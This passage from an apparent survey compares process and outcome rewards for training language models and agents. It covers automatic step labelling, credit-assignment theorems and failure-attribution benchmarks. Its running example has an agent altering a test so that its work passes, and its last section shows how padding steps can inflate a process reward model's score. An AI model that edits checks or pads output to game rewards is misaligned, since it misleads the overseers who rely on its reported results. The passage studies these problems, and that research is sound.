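The number of labels depends on how an episode is divided into steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) counts an average of 3.7 steps in the worked solutions to the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Language models write longer solutions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports averages of 12.4 steps on GSM8K and 14.3 on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Judging every step of a model's solution therefore takes twelve to fourteen verdicts on average, while comparing its final answer with the known answer gives one verdict without any step labels.

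Human labeling takes many hours. At a hypothetical 30 seconds each, the 800,000 step labels in PRM800K would have taken annotators about 6,700 hours. Tool calls take longer to judge because each comes with a result. At one minute per call, a reviewer would spend 40 minutes on a single billing repair, and reinforcement learning uses thousands of attempts. One way to save money is to send a step to a human annotator only when the automatic signals are uncertain, as ActPRM does, according to a survey by Zheng and colleagues.

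### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used computation instead of human annotators to label solution steps. A language model completes the solution several times from each step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The step's label is either the share of completions that reach the correct answer, or 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. The step labels are therefore computed from outcome labels on many extra solutions.

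Every step of every solution needs its own continuations, so the number of model runs is the number of solutions multiplied by the steps per solution and the continuations per step. *SCOPE* (2025) cites an estimate that this takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. According to *Math-Shepherd*, it still costs much less than human annotation.

OmegaPRM, the method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), saves runs by looking only for the first error. It uses binary search, which halves the range of possible positions each time. Take a 16-step solution with a wrong answer and a first error at step 11, and suppose the model writes eight continuations from each point it tests:

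1. After step 8, some continuations succeed, so the error lies in steps 9 to 16.
2. After step 12, none succeed, so it lies in steps 9 to 12.
3. After step 10, some succeed, which leaves steps 11 and 12.
4. After step 11, none succeed, so step 11 is the first error.

The search takes 4 × 8 = 32 runs, while testing after each of the first 15 steps would take 15 × 8 = 120. OmegaPRM also stores the continuations and starts later searches from them.

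The search assumes that a sound beginning will lead to at least one success and an unsound one to none. But if the model has a 10% chance of recovering from the error at step 11, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 57% of the time. When one does, the search moves past the error and never returns to it. On hard problems, even a sound beginning may produce no successes. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) therefore starts with 16 continuations and adds more until over ten succeed. If the model solves a problem only once in 20 attempts, this takes about 220 continuations. Automatic labels thus take the most computation on hard problems, where a developer might most want them.

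AdaptiveStep and *SCOPE* are two variants that require fewer resources. *SCOPE* samples complete solutions and merges their equivalent steps into a tree, so every sampled solution also becomes training data.

### What the cheap labels are worth

*SPARE* (2025) compares several kinds of automatic label with human labels on GSM8K. Labels from sampled continuations were right 85.0% of the time in Math-Shepherd's version and 87.3% in SPARE's. SPARE also offers a method that uses less compute, in which a language model compares the solution with a reference solution in a single pass. Its labels were right 87.5% of the time. At these rates, if errors were independent, a ten-step solution would have all its labels right only about a quarter of the time.

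Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team compared three sources of labels, and the model trained on continuation labels was the worst at finding errors. They attribute this to noise, because the labels depend heavily on the model that finishes the solutions, and that model may reach the right answer despite a wrong step. They then kept only the solutions for which the continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was, about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on these was significantly better at finding errors than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels.

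This result weakens the case for sampled continuations, because the team had to produce both kinds of label for all 860,000 samples before discarding most of them, and the judge's labels alone would have given a similar error-finder. Filtering makes more sense when no good judge is available. *Athena* (2025), which works on problems with images, keeps only the labels on which a weak and a strong model agree, and finds that a small number of them is enough.

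*Math-Shepherd* reports that its PRM beat one trained on PRM800K's human labels at choosing among finished solutions. This need not contradict the Qwen team, which found little difference between label sources on that task. A noisy step label can evidently be good enough for ranking solutions but a poor guide to where an error lies.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that searches guided by a process reward model (PRM) did no better than generating complete solutions and picking the best, even though the searches produced considerably more text. Step scores should be most valuable in such searches, which can use them to abandon weak attempts early, but the PRM's scores became less reliable as the reasoning got deeper. The search method with the best average rank used the PRM only to score finished solutions.

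### Training a PRM without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues avoid both human labels and known answers. Their method, uPRM, starts from an ordinary language model's own sense of which steps look right:

1. Take a solution and a candidate position j for its first error. Write a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after step j.
2. Find the probability that the language model gives to each sign, and add up the logarithms: S(j) = log p⁻ⱼ + Σ_{t<j} log p⁺ₜ. If j means "no error", every step gets a plus sign.
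3. Put several marked solutions into one text, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and average their scores.
4. Use reinforcement learning to train a PRM to propose error positions with high joint scores.

Suppose the language model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after each of the first two steps of the billing argument, and a minus sign a probability of 0.6 after step 3. Placing the error at step 3 then scores log(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6), or log 0.486. If a minus sign after step 4 has a probability of 0.5, placing the error there scores log(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5), or log 0.162, so the PRM learns to prefer step 3. The joint score could become misleadingly high when every solution in the text had the same error position, and the researchers had to correct for this.

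uPRM trained on the solutions in PRM800K without the labels. On ProcessBench, it was up to 15 percentage points better at finding first errors than the same language model judging each solution separately, and the gains were largest on the hardest problems. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 4.25 for an ordinary PRM, a difference of about ten processor-hours, which is tiny next to thousands of hours of annotation.

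That comparison shows that training can draw more out of a model's own judgement, and it leaves open how much human labels would have added. In choosing among eight solutions, uPRM was competitive with PRMs trained on human labels. But a model that sincerely believed customers owe the new plan's full price would teach uPRM the same mistake. (The section on exploiting the chosen unit covers uPRM as a reward in reinforcement learning.)

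### Recovering step rewards from totals

Someone with enough supermarket receipts could work out the price of each item even if the receipts showed only the total price. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome labels can work similarly. They assume that an episode's total reward is the sum of its step rewards, each of which depends on the current state and the action taken. The learner finds the reward function whose sums best match the observed totals, then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards.

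For any policy, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in its estimated average reward is at most a constant times

H^{3/2} · √(C · ln(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of episodes, and |R| is the number of reward functions considered. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often a pair occurs under the policy to how often it occurs in the data.

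Halving this limit on the error requires four times as many episodes. If episodes become twice as long and C stays the same, keeping the same limit requires eight times as many. This growth is polynomial, which theorists regard as manageable, but lengthening episodes from 5 steps to 40 still multiplies the number of episodes required by 512.

Errors could cancel within an episode. If the learner overvalues reading the log and undervalues running the tests by the same amount, every episode with one of each will still have the right total. The proof deals with this by using the fact that many episodes pass through the same state. They reach and leave it by different routes, so the errors would have to cancel in every combination of routes.

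The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on C. Suppose that at each of 40 tool calls, the data contain the right action half the time, while the policy of interest always takes it. If the state is just the number of the call, C is 2. If the state includes everything the agent has done so far, C is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, because only one episode in 2⁴⁰ gets every call right. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie point out that this happens when researchers treat a language model token by token, because its state is then the whole text so far. The theorem still holds in that case, but its guarantee is too weak to be useful.

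Later results also depend on coverage. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) derives a similar polynomial limit for preferences between whole episodes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents that collect their own data, gives an efficient algorithm for problems where good coverage is possible. It also proves that for some other problems, outcome feedback requires exponentially more data than step feedback.

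Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that when step rewards come from sampled continuations, an action's advantage, the change it makes in expected success, is a sound reward whichever policy writes the continuations. Rewarding expected success itself, which Math-Shepherd's labels estimate, can lead training to a worse policy. Intuitively, it rewards the agent again at every step for a good position that it reached only once. Segment Policy Optimization and CARL use the advantage, which is the safer choice given this result.

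### Mistakes that fade with distance

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, treats AI reasoning and factory inspection as the same problem and reaches a much less encouraging result for outcome labels. Suppose an agent is either on track or off track, with a 4% chance of switching at each step. A mistake at step 1 makes the agent more likely to be off track at step 2. But an agent that made a mistake may recover, and one that didn't may go wrong, so the two become harder to tell apart with every step.

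Emadi writes Δ² for a statistical measure of how different the two cases are just after the step, and η for the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. In the two-state example, η is (1 − 2 × 0.04)², or about 0.85. By the end of the episode, at most η^{H−t}Δ² of the difference is left. A test that uses only outcomes, with a combined error rate of at most ε, therefore needs

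n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^{H−t}Δ²)

episodes. If η is 0.85 and Δ² is 0.2, and we leave out the factor for ε, judging call 39 of the billing repair takes at least 6 episodes. Call 17 takes 210 and call 1 takes about 2,800.

Solving the formula for the number of steps gives the critical horizon, which is how far back a given number of episodes can reach. It is roughly ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η). With 10,000 episodes and Δ² at 0.2, the horizon is 47 steps if η is 0.85 and 72 if η is 0.90. A 50-step process would therefore need some labels before the end if η is 0.85, but not if it is 0.90. Collecting ten times as many episodes would extend the 47-step horizon by only 14 steps.

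Making more attempts at the same task helps even less, because their results tend to agree. On GSM8K, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 and found that 16 attempts reduced noise only as much as 2.2 independent ones would. This may understate how much extra attempts help GRPO, because part of the correlation probably comes from some problems being easier than others, and GRPO removes that part by comparing attempts at the same problem.

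Emadi tested the horizon itself only on artificial chains. With η at 0.7, the ability to recognise a bad step fell to chance about 23 steps from the end, close to the predicted 26. Nobody can yet calculate the horizon for a real coding agent, because that would require estimates of η and Δ² for its work.

### Where to put checkpoints

Developers can label only some of the steps. Emadi considers labels at every k-th step. If k is 10, a 40-call episode gets labels at calls 10, 20 and 30 as well as a final result. A mistake at call 17 then only has to remain visible until call 20.

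If the signal fades at a constant rate, spacing checkpoints evenly is best. The hardest step to judge is the one at the start of the longest gap between checkpoints, and even spacing makes that gap as short as possible. For an episode of H steps with m checkpoints, the minimum is H/(m + 1), rounded up. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checkpoints, even spacing gave a worst-case error of 0.41, while the other layouts gave 0.69 to 0.77.

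The table applies this to a 40-call episode, again with η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2. The prices, $10 for a final test and $50 for each checkpoint, come from Emadi's example of a computer-chip factory.

| Checkpoints | Longest gap | Episodes needed, at least | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 calls | 3,328 | $33,280 |
| 1 | 20 | 129 | $7,740 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | $4,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | $3,780 |
| 7 | 5 | 11 | $3,960 |
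| 39 | 1 | 6 | $11,760 |

The first few checkpoints cut the cost a lot, and adding more hardly changes it until the labels become very dense. Four checkpoints divide the episode into five parts, which happens to match the five subgoals of the billing repair. Different prices would change which option costs least. For example, if the final test cost ten cents, using outcomes alone would cost $333, less than any other row.

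When the signal fades at different rates, it is best to place each checkpoint as late as the available data allow, which puts more of them where the signal fades fastest. In one of Emadi's examples, a company has 50 contacts with each customer, and the early ones blur the signal most. The company needs only one checkpoint, at contact 16 instead of the midpoint. For a coding agent, this might mean checking more often during diagnosis than during a routine test run.

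These calculations assume that checkpoints are accurate. A noisy judge uses up some of the signal, so the gaps have to be shorter.

### Why both theorems can be true

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie find polynomial growth, while Emadi finds exponential growth under different assumptions. Emadi attributes the difference to coverage, saying it worsens exponentially with length in deep processes where each step can fail. Emadi doesn't prove this, but the earlier example shows how it can happen. When the state includes the whole history, C reaches 2⁴⁰ after 40 choices between two actions, and the first theorem then allows for an exponential amount of data.

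Coverage is a less convincing explanation when there are only a few possible states. An agent that keeps switching between on track and off track produces plenty of examples of both, so C can stay small however long the episode is. The more important difference then is that Emadi's minimum applies to a test that compares only final results, while the method of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also uses the record of the states in between. With that record, a learner could find from late calls that agents with the right diagnosis usually succeed, and from early calls which actions lead to the right diagnosis, without having to trace call 1 all the way to the result.

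Outcome labels should therefore work best where a learner can recognise the same situation, such as "the cause is known" or "one test still fails", in many episodes. They should work poorly where every episode looks unique.

### The claimed n/log n saving

Guo's thesis considers a verifier, a model that learns to judge whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. Guo claims that for chains of H steps (n in the thesis), training a verifier with outcome labels requires about H/ln H times as many examples as training it with step labels. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The claim assumes that different models can reach the same answers by different steps, since otherwise the steps would add no information beyond the answers. Guo's claim is compatible with the theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, which allows polynomial differences.

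The proof is doubtful, however. For T examples, the theorem puts the verifier's error at no more than d·H·ln(T/H)/T with step labels and no less than d·H·ln(T)/T with outcome labels, where d measures the complexity of the models. Both expressions contain the factor d·H, so their ratio is only ln(T)/ln(T/H). For 100,000 examples of 20 steps, that ratio is about 1.35, far below 6.7. Guo also acknowledges that d is so large for current models that the bounds can't be used to estimate how many examples they need.

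The thesis's experiment is better evidence. On MATH, verifiers needed 4.8 times as many outcome-labeled examples as step-labeled ones to reach a 15% error rate.

But the step-labelled data still contain about three times as many labels, because there are 14.3 steps per solution and only 4.8 times fewer solutions. If labels are the only cost, a step label has to cost less than a third as much as an outcome label to be worth buying. It can't when a program checks the answer for free, but it easily can when a person has to read the solution anyway, because one reading provides all the labels. Long agent episodes are expensive to generate as well as to label, which also favours getting more information from each one.

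### Process and outcome rewards in training

Palandye and colleagues compared process and outcome rewards directly in July 2026. They used GRPO to train a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for too many steps. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

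| Reward | Correct answers, 1,319 problems | Valid reasoning, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

Process rewards clearly led to more accurate answers. Palandye and colleagues also conclude that these rewards made the reasoning more valid, but their own table shows the opposite for the process-only model. Its solutions were long and often contradicted themselves. Adding a small outcome reward was associated with much better reasoning and lowered accuracy by less than three points, although 45 problems are too few for precise figures.

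The study doesn't show that step labels were worth their cost. Its process reward used a complete worked solution to each problem, while its outcome reward used only the answer. The study also combined the step verdicts into one number per attempt, so the gain came from more information about each attempt rather than from finer credit assignment, which the study did not test.

Other training results are mixed. PRIME's token rewards sped up training without extra labelling, while BIRD-RL's extra rewards did harm. Finer rewards may help when they come from something reliable, such as a reference solution, and hurt when they only measure plausibility. That wouldn't explain why the rule-based rewards of Liu, Dhole and colleagues, which were also reliable, didn't help.

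### An experiment that could settle it

None of these training comparisons gave every unit the same labelling budget. A decisive experiment would train copies of one agent on the same tasks, with the same algorithm and labelling budget. One copy would get a verdict on each episode, and the others on each subgoal, tool call or reasoning step. The budget would cover more episodes with coarser labels, and the cost of generating those episodes would count towards it. A single judge should supply all the labels, so that differences in its accuracy aren't confused with differences in the unit. The final test would have to be one the agents couldn't alter.

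Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Giving another copy of the agent step verdicts averaged into one score per episode would separate the value of extra information from the value of finer credit. Repeating the experiment with episodes of perhaps 10, 40 and 160 tool calls would test the effect of length, which the theories disagree about most. If the agent with outcome labels needs only moderately more episodes as tasks get longer, the conditions of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie probably hold for real agents. If that agent stops learning from its early calls while the agents with checkpoints continue to improve, Emadi's horizon is a practical limit, and the length at which this happens would give a first estimate of η.

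## Whether judges can find the step that went wrong

A step label is worth paying for only if the judge puts it on the right step, and with agents judges often don't. The evidence comes from research on failure attribution, in which a judge reads the record of a failed episode and says where it went wrong. Researchers score the judge in three ways:

- Step accuracy is the share of episodes in which the judge names exactly the step that annotators marked.
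- Agent accuracy applies when several agents divide the work. It is the share of episodes in which the judge blames the right one.
- Step accuracy with a tolerance of k also accepts answers up to k steps away from the marked one.

If annotators had marked tool call 17 of the billing repair, a judge that answered 15 would be wrong on the strict measure but right with a tolerance of two.

### Which error counts

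A failed episode can contain many errors. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked 295 errors in 44 failed episodes of Magentic-One, a system in which a coordinator directs agents that browse the web, read files and run code. Agents recover from some errors, so the first one may be unrelated to the failure.

The best-known test of failure attribution is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built around the "decisive error". Let Z be 1 if an episode fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the failed episode with the mistake at step t corrected. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have rescued the episode:

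t* = min{t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0}

The definition also assumes that the actions after the correction are right. Taken literally, this makes almost any early mistake decisive, because an episode with no further mistakes will usually succeed. Barke and colleagues instead look for the "critical failure", the first failure from which the agents never recover.

The two approaches pick different steps in one Magentic-One episode, in which the web-browsing agent couldn't reliably open some documents. Who&When marks that failure, at step 3, as decisive. But the coordinator got around it by passing the job to the file-reading agent. That agent saved the document in one place and then, at step 33, tried to read it from another, where no file existed. The task never recovered, and Barke and colleagues mark step 33. A judge that gave this more useful answer would be scored as 30 steps off on Who&When.

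The billing repair has the same ambiguity. Suppose the agent mistypes a command at call 5 and reruns it correctly at call 6, misreads the cause of the overcharge at call 12, and changes the test at call 17. Call 5 is the first error, but it did no harm. Call 12 is the first error that the agent never corrected. But if the agent had left the test alone at call 17, it might have seen the test fail and found the correct fix, so a reviewer could reasonably blame call 17 too.

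*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows more than one step to be blamed for a failure. It also points out that annotators can rarely check whether correcting a step would have made the episode succeed, because they have neither a perfect replacement action nor a way to rerun everything after it.

### Three ways to read a log

Who&When contains 184 failed episodes from 127 multi-agent systems answering questions that required web searches, files or calculations. An algorithm designed the systems behind 126 of the episodes, which have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each episode. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

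Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to language models in three ways:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge sees one more step at a time and stops at the first that it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the judge says which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step is left.

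The table gives the results for GPT-4o. In each pair, the judge had the correct answer to the task for the first figure but not the second.

| Reading method | Agent accuracy, long logs | Step accuracy, short logs | Step accuracy, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 55.2% / 53.4% | 12.5% / 13.5% | 5.3% / 3.5% |
| Step by step | 34.5% / 32.8% | 25.5% / 15.3% | 7.0% / 8.8% |
| Binary search | 51.7% / 36.2% | 24.0% / 16.6% | 6.9% / 6.9% |
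| Random choice | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Reading all at once was best for naming the agent and worst for naming the exact step. Without the correct answer, all three methods did worse than random choice at finding the step in short logs. With some tolerance, the ranking on the long logs changed:

| Tolerance | All at once | Step by step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 4.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% |
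| 1 step | 12.1% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| 2 steps | 19.8% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| 3 steps | 30.2% | 18.1% | 22.4% |
| 5 steps | 43.1% | 33.6% | 36.2% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the exact-step result to language models' difficulty in retrieving one detail from a long text. A judge that reads step by step considers each step separately, so when it recognises the mistake, it also has the right step number. But it has to decide before seeing how the episode ends, and if it stops at a harmless early slip, its answer may be far from the decisive step. A judge with the whole log can trace the failure back to roughly the right place, even if it then picks a neighbouring step.

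The billing agent's five subgoals average eight tool calls each, so a judge that is usually within a few calls of the error could often name the right subgoal. But the all-at-once judge was within five steps of the error less than half the time, and five steps either way is an 11-step window, which covers a large part of a shorter log.

GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long logs rose to 12.3% when it combined the two ways of reading, first naming an agent from the whole log and then checking only that agent's steps one by one. This took about 149,000 tokens per log, compared with 17,000 for reading all at once.

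### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on Who&When logs in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest step accuracy on the short logs, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest on the long ones, at 39.3%. The long-log scores are consistent with a test set of 28 logs, in which case the true rate behind the 39.3% could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%.

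The same models were much better at naming the agent. Claude Opus 5 blamed the right agent in 82.1% of the long logs but found the right step in only 35.7%, so in nearly half the logs it named the right agent but the wrong step. Naming the agent is easier because Magentic-One has only five agents, and the web-browsing agent makes more of the decisive errors than any other. A judge could score well by blaming that agent every time.

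Safety work also shows a gap between noticing trouble and locating it. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 agent episodes in which nobody attacks the agent. In 430 of them, the agent still does something dangerous, such as sending a payment without confirming the recipient. The researchers made most of these risky episodes by inserting one to three errors into safe ones, so they knew where the errors were. The table gives F1 scores on the synthetic episodes, counting any answer within three steps of a marked error as correct.

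| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tell risky episodes from safe ones | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Find them and choose among 5 types of risk | 45.9 | 81.6 |
| Find them and choose among 12 types of risk | 36.1 | 73.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the last task in the main comparison, 36.7. That figure exaggerates the difficulty of locating errors, because the judge also has to classify them. The second row measures location more fairly. People do almost as well there as at spotting risky episodes, but the model does far worse, even though the tolerance covers seven steps and episodes average 24. Real episodes may be harder, since the researchers kept only the synthetic ones that all three annotators had accepted.

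### What a guess would score

A judge can score well without reading anything if the marked step is usually in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, correct for this by comparing each method with three rules: always name the first step, always name the middle step, or always name the last step. They choose the best rule on a random half of the episodes, measure its accuracy on the other half, and repeat this over many random splits. A method's lift is

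L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

A method gets credit only if its lift stays above zero after statistical tests that allow for the number of comparisons.

The correction matters most for τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. Always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three groups of failures. Every method the researchers tried, including a GPT-4o judge, did worse on these groups. Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up or handed the customer to a person. Such episodes have no step that made success impossible, so by convention the label goes on the point where the agent gave up.

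The researchers also replayed the agent's actions against a fresh copy of the database to look for a step after which the task could no longer succeed, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On the failures with a confirmed step, the positional rules fell to near chance. The share of failures with such a step ranged from 2% for one agent's shop tasks to 87% in a newer set of telecom tasks. For a coding agent it was 7.6%, presumably because an agent can undo most edits. By this standard the billing repair has no decisive step, since the agent could have restored the test at any time before it finished.

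On Who&When, guessing by position is much less successful:

| Method | Step accuracy, short logs | Step accuracy, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best positional rule | 16% (first step) | 12% (last step) |
| Best of the three reading methods with GPT-4o (2025) | 26% | 9% |
| Best commercial model tested by Zheng and colleagues | 52% | 39% |

On the long logs, all three reading methods therefore did worse than always naming the last step, and combining two of them did about as well as that rule, at 12.3%. The 2026 scores are well above both rules, though they come from a smaller test set on which the rules might score differently. Naagarajan and Streif likewise find that several published systems beat such rules, scoring up to 3.2 times as high. In the 30 comparisons they ran themselves, the judge beat the rules in only six, all involving mathematical solutions. One published method for agents,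 run with its official code, scored 15.1%, while always naming the first step scored 15.9%.

Recent judges have some skill at finding the faulty step in agents' work, but a raw score can't show how much. HINTBench has no positional comparison and would benefit from one.

### Why models miss the step

Part of the problem is that judges and annotators use different definitions of "decisive". When Naagarajan and Streif gave a Mistral judge the annotators' rule for omissions, which puts the label on the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one group of airline tasks and from 5% to 31% on another.

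Later steps can also look worse than the original mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that clicks the wrong link at step 12 and then spends many steps trying to recover. The click looks ordinary, while the failed recovery attempts look like errors. The paper's method, SOAP, scores how unusual each step looks to a language model, then passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps that the model attends to when reading it. Using a 9-billion-parameter model, and without being given the correct answers, SOAP found the mistaken step in 47.6% of the short Who&When logs and 34.5% of the long ones. The same model scored 17.5% and 11.5% when it read each log at once.

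When records are long, judges also settle on a plausible explanation before they have read enough. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) had judges give a diagnosis, then spend three more turns challenging it and looking for evidence they had not yet examined. On 50 failures with a median record length of 286,000 tokens, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score from 0.471 to 0.608, while only asking it to reconsider gave 0.479. But with GPT-5.5, either method raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569.

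Those scores are for identifying the type of failure. On a separate set of 33 research episodes, where the judge had to locate the earliest harmful passage, searching raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 18% to 24% and Opus 4.8's from 9% to 15%, or two more episodes for each model. On the short Who&When logs, where there was little left to read, the extra turns reduced GPT-5.5's accuracy from 51.6% to 43.7%. Raj and colleagues suggest that the repeated challenges pushed it to abandon correct answers.

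A judge can sometimes find the faulty step in a long record while reading less of it. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces back through the agents' handoffs, then gives the judge full detail only on the steps that fed into that result and an outline of the rest. In four comparisons, this was slightly more accurate than the best of ten earlier methods and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also traces how errors spread, then has a model assess whether repairing each of up to four candidate steps would have prevented the failure. This method beat the previous best step accuracy on Who&When by 4.4 percentage points on the short logs and 3.5 on the long ones.

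Zheng and colleagues propose a different explanation, that models hold information about the faulty step but fail to use it in their answers. They trained probes on the models' internal activity to pick out the marked step. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found it in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attended to the faulty step and the parts that produced its answer, which raised the accuracy of the model's own answers to 30.2%.

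The second result is good evidence that some usable information was not being used. The probe result is harder to interpret because the probes were trained on labelled examples and may have learned the annotators' habits, including where they tend to place the label. Zheng and colleagues did not compare the probes with positional rules, and they used probes only on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their finding may not explain why Claude Opus 5 misses the step.

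### Why errors in mathematics are easier to locate

ProcessBench, which earlier sections used to compare process reward models, consists of written solutions to mathematics problems. The judge has to name the first wrong step or confirm that there is none. Naagarajan and Streif included 2,221 of its faulty solutions in their audit. On these solutions, the positional rules did only about 1.1 times as well as random choice, compared with 1.9 to 3.3 times on sets of agent episodes. All six comparisons that survived their correction came from ProcessBench, so scores on it are much better evidence that a judge has understood what it read than scores on the agent episodes are.

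Smaller models are still far from perfect at finding the step that went wrong. In the Qwen team's comparison of label sources, the best 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) had an F1 score of 56.5 on ProcessBench. Later, uPRM, which was trained without any labels, improved on an untrained judge.

Several features of mathematics make a judge's work easier. Everything needed to check a line is usually in the problem or the lines above it, whereas an agent's step may depend on a web page or database that the judge can't see. The solutions are short, averaging 12 to 14 steps for common problem sets. And the label marks the first error, whether or not it caused the wrong answer, so nobody has to work out how the solution would have continued without it. That last advantage weakens when models correct themselves, as Yang and colleagues found. It is then unclear whether a repaired mistake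 should count as the error, as in the Magentic-One episode where the agents recovered from the failure at step 3 but not from the one at step 33.

PRMs' success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that step labels will work for agents. The same judge could do much worse with agents, because the evidence is harder to get and the right answer is less clear.

### What replay could settle

Researchers could resolve the disagreement over labels by experiment. They could restart a failed episode just before a suspect step, correct that step, and let the agent continue several times. For comparison, they would also restart it from the same point without the correction, since some attempts would succeed by luck.

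Suppose we rerun the billing agent ten times under each condition. From call 12, it succeeds once without a correction and eight times with the right diagnosis. From call 17, it succeeds once without a correction and five times when it can't edit the test. Both steps then mattered, the diagnosis somewhat more, and a judge should get credit for naming either. If most failures were like this, exact step accuracy would be the wrong measure, and a set of steps or a subgoal would be a better target. If a single step usually accounted for most of the difference in success rate, the labels would be sound and the judges' low scores would reflect real mistakes.

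Testing all 40 calls this way would take 800 partial reruns for one episode, so researchers would probably test only the steps that a judge or annotator suggested. They would also need an environment that can restart from any point. Yeh and colleagues consider that impractical in most settings, but it should be feasible for coding agents that work on copies of a project.

A cheaper improvement would be to collect independent labels from several experts for each episode and report how often they choose the same step. If experts agreed on the exact step in 60% of Who&When's short logs, a model that found it in 52% would be close to the limit of what the labels can measure.

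## Whether training teaches models to exploit the chosen unit

Even a judge that usually finds the right step can mislead training, because the policy writes the text that the judge divides into steps. If writing more, fewer or longer steps raises the reward, training will probably reinforce that behavior.

Suppose a PRM scores the first three steps of the billing argument at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, where the third step claims that the customer owes the new plan's full price. The agent could add three harmless steps that restate the dates and plans, each scored 0.9, or it could stop after its first step.

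| What the agent writes | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three original steps | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| The same steps and three restatements | 4.7 | 0.78 | 0.2 |
| The first step only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The restatements more than double the sum and also raise the mean, although the argument is as wrong as before. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) give the general rule for the mean in *EST-PRM*. Adding m steps with average score a to k steps with average score b changes the mean by (a − b) × m/(k + m). Here that is 0.23 × 3/6, or about 0.12. Padding therefore raises the mean whenever the new steps score above the current average, which is easy to achieve in a solution that contains a mistake.

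Padding can't raise the minimum. But as the last row shows, an answer that says almost nothing has a high minimum because it contains no bad step, even though it solves nothing.

### Summed scores and the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared two ways of combining step scores during training. They trained a process reward model (PRM) on PRM800K and used it to reward three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Their method, PURE, finds the lowest-scoring step, credits that step and every earlier one with its score, and gives later steps no credit.

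In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score rᵢ by a weight:

wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the weighted scores in the billing example add up to 0.201 before padding and 0.203 after.

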